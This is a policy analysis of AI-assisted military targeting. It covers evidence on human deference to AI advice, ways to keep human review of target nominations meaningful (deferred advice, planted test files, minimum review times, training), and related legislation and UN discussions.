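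Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. The analysis excluded simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to AI-written intelligence summaries than to probability scores.

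Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 association is also exploratory, but it suggests a sensible way to use warnings. Software could watch the edges of the picture and pause an attack when someone approached, and a person could decide whether to resume. Lewis and Ilachinski think AI may be able to pause an attack when certain risk factors appear.

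The comparison with unaided people is more relevant to a commander deciding whether to give staff a tool, because the law requires people to make targeting decisions. People with AI advice did clearly better on average than people without it, but the experiments covered very different tasks and their results varied widely. Better average performance also does not necessarily make civilians safer, since a reviewer could become more accurate overall by recognising many more fighters while approving attacks on a few more civilians.

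### What do armies buy?

Lewis and Ilachinski want armies to use AI to protect civilians, but report that they do not see armed forces seeking equipment for that purpose. Armies bought precision bombs to hit targets more effectively, though these bombs can also reduce civilian harm. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds that claims of better legal compliance are hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza, where faster targeting may encourage staff to rely on unverified AI output.

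This objection is about what armies choose to build, and it leaves open whether warning tools would work. We can learn little from Lavender's record, for example, about software that compares old and new photographs. But if an army does not use a warning tool, it cannot cite that tool's benefits to defend a system that nominates people as targets.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

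AI advice can make strikes more accurate but still lead to more mistaken strikes if it increases the number of strikes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, of which 10 per cent hit the wrong target. AI advice halves the error rate to 5 per cent but lets the army carry out 300 strikes. The number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 15. Halving the error rate reduces the number of mistaken strikes only if the total number of strikes less than doubles.

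The additional strikes may also be less accurate than the original ones, because an army usually attacks its best-documented targets first. If the first 100 strikes had an error rate of 5 per cent and the other 200 had a rate of 8 per cent, there would be 21 wrongful strikes.

Tools that protect civilians can also make more strikes possible. David Deptula, a retired American general who welcomes such tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some targets in Syria took more than 45 days to approve in 2015 because commanders had to be certain that no civilians would be harmed. Software that gave this assurance in minutes would make each strike safer, but it would also remove a limit on the number of strikes. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, sees a tension between that speed and a thorough assessment of who is nearby.

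A policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warns that using AI advice at speed and scale could increase civilian harm. The campaign group Article 36 says the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation". The figures from Somalia fit this concern, although AI's part in them is unknown.

More strikes may not increase civilian deaths overall, because an accurate strike may replace an artillery barrage or a ground assault on a crowded district. Deptula recalled that strict rules once led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. A fair assessment would compare whole campaigns with and without AI advice, including the attacks that each side would otherwise have made. The rules on verification and proportionality help little with that comparison because they apply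 to one attack at a time. Margulies's reading of constant care, which covers military operations as a whole, gives a firmer basis for asking a state to consider total civilian deaths.

### The missing comparison

No public data compare civilian harm from similar strikes with and without AI advice. Just Security calls on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose when targeting algorithms contribute to civilian harm. That would be a useful start, but it would not show how often the same algorithms contributed to strikes that harmed no one. Margulies identifies the same problem in press investigations of American air strikes, which report questionable strikes but not the total number of strikes.

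Case studies have a similar weakness. Lewis and Ilachinski examined the Kabul strike and concluded that several of their proposed functions might have helped prevent it. But a review of one known disaster cannot show how many false alarms the software would have raised on other days, or whether the crew would still have heeded its alarms.

Experience in Afghanistan shows why the effects of precautions need to be measured. CNA's analysis of incidents led international forces to change their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year, without any AI advice. Other measures that looked sensible backfired. For example, forces stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few had hurt civilians, but later analysis found that this increased total harm by removing one of the soldiers' few ways to warn drivers.

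CNA also tracked the share of strikes that harmed civilians, and in January 2011 it noticed that this share was rising for several types of operation. Commanders made changes, and the share fell again. To evaluate AI advice in the same way, an army would have to record which tools its staff used for every strike, including those that went well, and find out who had been killed.

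## What would keep human review from becoming a formality?

If an army's strike records show that reviewers miss too many mistakes, it can change what reviewers see, how long they have, and how it trains and tests them. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from civilian experiments, so it can show which are promising but not how many wrong target nominations each would stop.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

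A reviewer could open the file without the system's score or label, record whether the person appears to be a lawful target and how certain the reviewer is, and only then see the system's advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 online workers. With help from a simulated AI, participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with one that tasted similar. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Taken together, the designs that made people decide, wait or ask significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with the immediate displays, but did not eliminate it. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy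 effortful thinking benefited most. An officer who finds the extra step annoying might enter a guess just to unlock the advice.

Hiding the system's score from the reviewer is not enough in targeting, because a reviewer who knows that a file came from the system also knows that the system nominated the person in it. To conceal that, the army would have to mix in files on people the system had not nominated. If these made up half of the files, the workload would double.

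Recording a reviewer's judgement both before and after they see AI advice would also let an army measure how often the advice changes reviewers' minds, which approvals alone cannot show. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a common measure of reliance does not distinguish people who follow an AI from people who had already reached the same answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after they saw AI advice.

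The form should also let reviewers answer "I don't know". In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent with it. When money depended on their answers, the figures were 39 and 7 per cent. In targeting, the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a reviewer who stops doubting after seeing the advice will not apply that presumption.

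### Explanations, uncertainty and contrary evidence

Explanations can make reviewers defer more to an AI system, although designers often add them to improve review. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this with decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to make the wrong decision, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. Deference was already high without any explanation. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, one group made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time and another 76 per cent.

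In other experiments, reported in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used AI advice to predict incomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes. Analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether they appeared one by one or all at once.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that richer displays changed how often people followed advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. An army that judged a new display by how often officers overrode the AI could therefore mistake indiscriminate rejection for careful review.

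These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which people managing uninhabited vehicles made better decisions when they could see an adviser's reasoning. One possible reason is that an explanation helps only if the reader can check it. A reviewer has no way to test "He often telephones fighters", though it sounds convincing, but a reviewer who reads "The latest photograph of this building is ten years old" knows to ask for a newer one.

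Displays of uncertainty have a mixed record too. The confidence figure in Buçinca's experiment was among the designs that worked less well. A list of contrary evidence, such as a suspect's name on a clinic's payroll, seems more useful because it gives the reviewer a specific fact to investigate. But none of these experiments tested such a list, and a system that has misread a relief worker's phone records may not recognise the evidence that would clear him. It would be safer to have a second analyst argue that the target is civilian, as the inspector general recommended for strike teams after the Kabul strike. That requires staff, and the analyst needs enough standing to be heard.

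### Sources the system has not used

The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that a system's output must never be the only basis for a legal assessment. Users should check that output against all other intelligence reasonably available. In the earlier hypothetical example, checking against an independent source cut the share of wrong approvals from 35 to about 11 per cent.

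To apply this rule, reviewers have to know which reports the system has already used. The software would need to list them beside each nomination so that an officer does not count the same intercept twice. Adding more AI systems could weaken the review if their agreement pressures a reviewer to conform. The main drawback of the rule is that it takes drones, analysts and time that units may need elsewhere.

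### Minimum times and limits on volume

An army could set a minimum review time by having the software block approval until, say, ten minutes have passed. The closest evidence comes from the 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment, but the software hid the advice during that wait, so participants had only the picture to think about. An officer who has already seen a score of 95 per cent may simply wait for the button to unlock. In the earlier experiment with circuit boards, people who inspected the boards after a robot had done so spent as long searching as the others but found fewer defects. A minimum time is therefore more likely to help if the reviewer must also complete a task, such as examining a recent image or writing down what would show that the target was civilian.

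A minimum time for each check limits how many nominations can be reviewed. With eight hours each for review, 20 reviewers could give 160 nominations two separate half-hour checks. Such a cap helps because a commander who wants to go faster has to find more staff instead of shortening the checks.

The cap would need exceptions for urgent threats, and commanders under pressure might describe ordinary targets as urgent. Recording each exception and the reason for it would make this easier to detect. The ICRC recommends a looser version of the same idea that it calls "tactical patience," in which armed forces would slow down at certain points to leave time for deliberation.

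### Training

Warning reviewers that a system makes mistakes does little by itself. The medical students in the earlier prescribing experiment knew the alerts were sometimes wrong, but many followed them anyway. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which measures applied at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

Training seems to work better when people experience the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control system. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. Equivalent training for target reviewers would require realistic files with known answers and would have to be repeated regularly.

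### Logs and planted errors

A log could record how long each review took, which sources the reviewer opened, and what the reviewer decided and why. It would not show whether reviewers rejected the right names. To check that, the army needs some nominations whose correct answer it already knows.

Airport security services use a similar method. Their software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An army could plant false nominations among the real ones, along with some known to be correct. Let d be the share of planted false nominations that reviewers reject (their detection rate), r the share of planted correct ones that they reject, and R the share of real nominations that they reject. If w is the share of real nominations that are wrong, then

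R = wd + (1 − w)r

and so

w = (R − r) / (d − r)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose reviewers reject 60 per cent of the planted false nominations, 5 per cent of the planted correct ones and 20 per cent of the real ones. The army can then estimate, before striking anyone, that about 27 per cent of the real nominations are wrong, as are about 14 per cent of those that reviewers approve.

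If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the army will underestimate the share of approvals that are wrong. In the same example, if reviewers catch only 40 per cent of real errors, about 32 per cent of approvals are wrong, more than twice the estimate. The best planted errors would be past nominations that investigators later found to be mistaken, with names and places changed.

Testing reviewers with planted files would take little time. Reviewing a hundred files at half an hour each would take 50 hours, and if reviewers caught 60, that would put the true detection rate between roughly 50 and 69 per cent. The serious danger is that somebody attacks a planted target. To prevent that, the files would have to describe invented people at invented addresses, and the software would have to remove the files before any approval reached a strike unit.

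Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2007 study of visual search, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets appeared often and they received feedback.

### What governments have promised and campaigners want

The American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy says that states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding. It also addresses automation bias through training, and the evidence that training works is relatively weak unless trainees experience failures. Human Rights Watch criticises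 such declarations for using abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure what the law already requires.

In its 16 recommendations, the ICRC says developers should test how people interact with a system, including whether they rely on it too much, and repeat the tests whenever its use changes. After operations, armed forces should review how users responded to the system's advice, and suspend the system if they find problems. The recommendations set no minimum review time or detection rate. In its FAQ, the ICRC adds that decision support cannot fix a targeting policy that is already unlawful.

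Human Rights Watch goes further and wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure, among other things, that systems operate at a speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, similarly calls for a halt to AI-generated target recommendations until new rules exist. Under its proposed rules, AI could not be the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, states would have to disclose their targeting tools and any resulting harm, and people could refuse the use of their personal data.

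Of the remedies, only a moratorium would remove the risk of deference to nominations. It would also remove whatever accuracy the systems add, and armies would return to human analysts, whose error rates are largely unknown. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as a "basis" for a decision. A ban that covered nominations but allowed software to warn of civilians would keep more of the potential benefits described earlier.

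Britain is moving towards faster targeting. According to Human Rights Watch, British forces tried out a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in AI-enabled weapons, a phrase that leaves open how much time or evidence a reviewer needs. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control in the British plans and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain would struggle to tell whether its reviewers were catching mistakes.

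### The bills in Congress

In May and June 2026, American senators introduced several bills on military AI. The table, which draws on Just Security's comparison, shows how each would affect human review.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions for human review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, with a waiver for extraordinary circumstances |
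| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Names an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements; operators assess outputs for legality; tests include realistic civilian presence |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires training in working with machines and the retention of targeting records |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Sends uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review; requires audits of high-consequence uses |
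| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Sorts AI systems by how much human judgement they need; requires testing throughout a system's life |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Studies how AI affects operators' skills and where it improves or degrades their performance |

Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs would help when a system gives a confidence score of 55 per cent, but not when it makes a confident mistake, which a reviewer is most likely to miss. Slotkin's waiver requires a system to make no more errors than trained human operators. That comparison is sensible, but the Pentagon would first have to measure how often its operators are wrong. The Kelly and Cotton bill is the only one that directly addresses loss of skill, and it mainly orders a study.

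None of the bills specifies how much time or independent information a reviewer must have, and none limits the pace of operations. They also focus on the decision to use force, although AI advice can influence a target list much earlier.

Several of these ideas entered the annual defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly had added a provision to keep authority over lethal force with humans. The Senate's version would require commanders to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and would require the Pentagon to train personnel to question and override AI outputs. It kept Slotkin's prohibitions but dropped the waiver.

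The House proposal deals more directly with decision support. It would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that includes operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". The Pentagon would have to write rules on testing, training, human intervention and record-keeping, so the department the rules are meant to restrain would largely decide how strict they are.

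Negotiators from the two chambers decide which provisions survive. Their compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day, The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported that the bill set no limits on the war with Iran. The bill was not yet law, and Directive 3000.09 still applied to weapons, not to software that only advises. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, but a staff that uses AI to nominate targets does not need one.

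Any new rules would also need people to enforce them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### Do the UN talks cover decision support?

The broader of two separate UN discussions concerns military AI as a whole. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect views on the subject. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. These talks can cover decision support, but so far they have produced submissions and general principles, and no binding rules for the people who review targets.

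The other discussion, on autonomous weapons, has gone further. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

That decision does not directly apply to decision support, because a human still decides on each attack. But a system whose operators approved everything might fall within the rules if the final text required human intervention to involve real judgement. If any human approval were enough, an army could avoid the rules by adding someone to approve every attack.

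### Would careful review help a faster enemy?

The strongest practical objection to these remedies is that an army that reviews its targets carefully may lose to one that does not. Bill Bender, a retired American general who supports congressional oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily and that the challenge would be to loosen them quickly enough as the technology improved.

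A force must still take precautions when its enemy acts hastily. Under Article 51(8) of AP I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, expressly including the precautions in Article 57. But those precautions need only be feasible, and feasibility takes military considerations into account, so the law already allows a shorter check when waiting would lead to deaths.

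Careful review is also feasible for most targets in a long air campaign. Just Security cites a count by Airwars of 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. Giving each target a one-hour final check would take only 54 analysts, each reviewing for eight hours a day, and software that saves staff time on other work could free some of them.

Speed also has military disadvantages. The ICRC warns that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, which endangers soldiers as well as civilians. A strike on the wrong building also wastes a munition and leaves the real target intact.

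The objection is most convincing for targets that appear briefly. If an enemy can fire a rocket and move the launcher within five minutes, a half-hour review lets the launcher escape and fire again. An army can prepare by checking in advance where civilians live and which sites it must not hit. A short check may then be enough, because the launch is direct evidence that the target is a launcher, although the Patriot crews in 2003 also thought their targets were plainly hostile.
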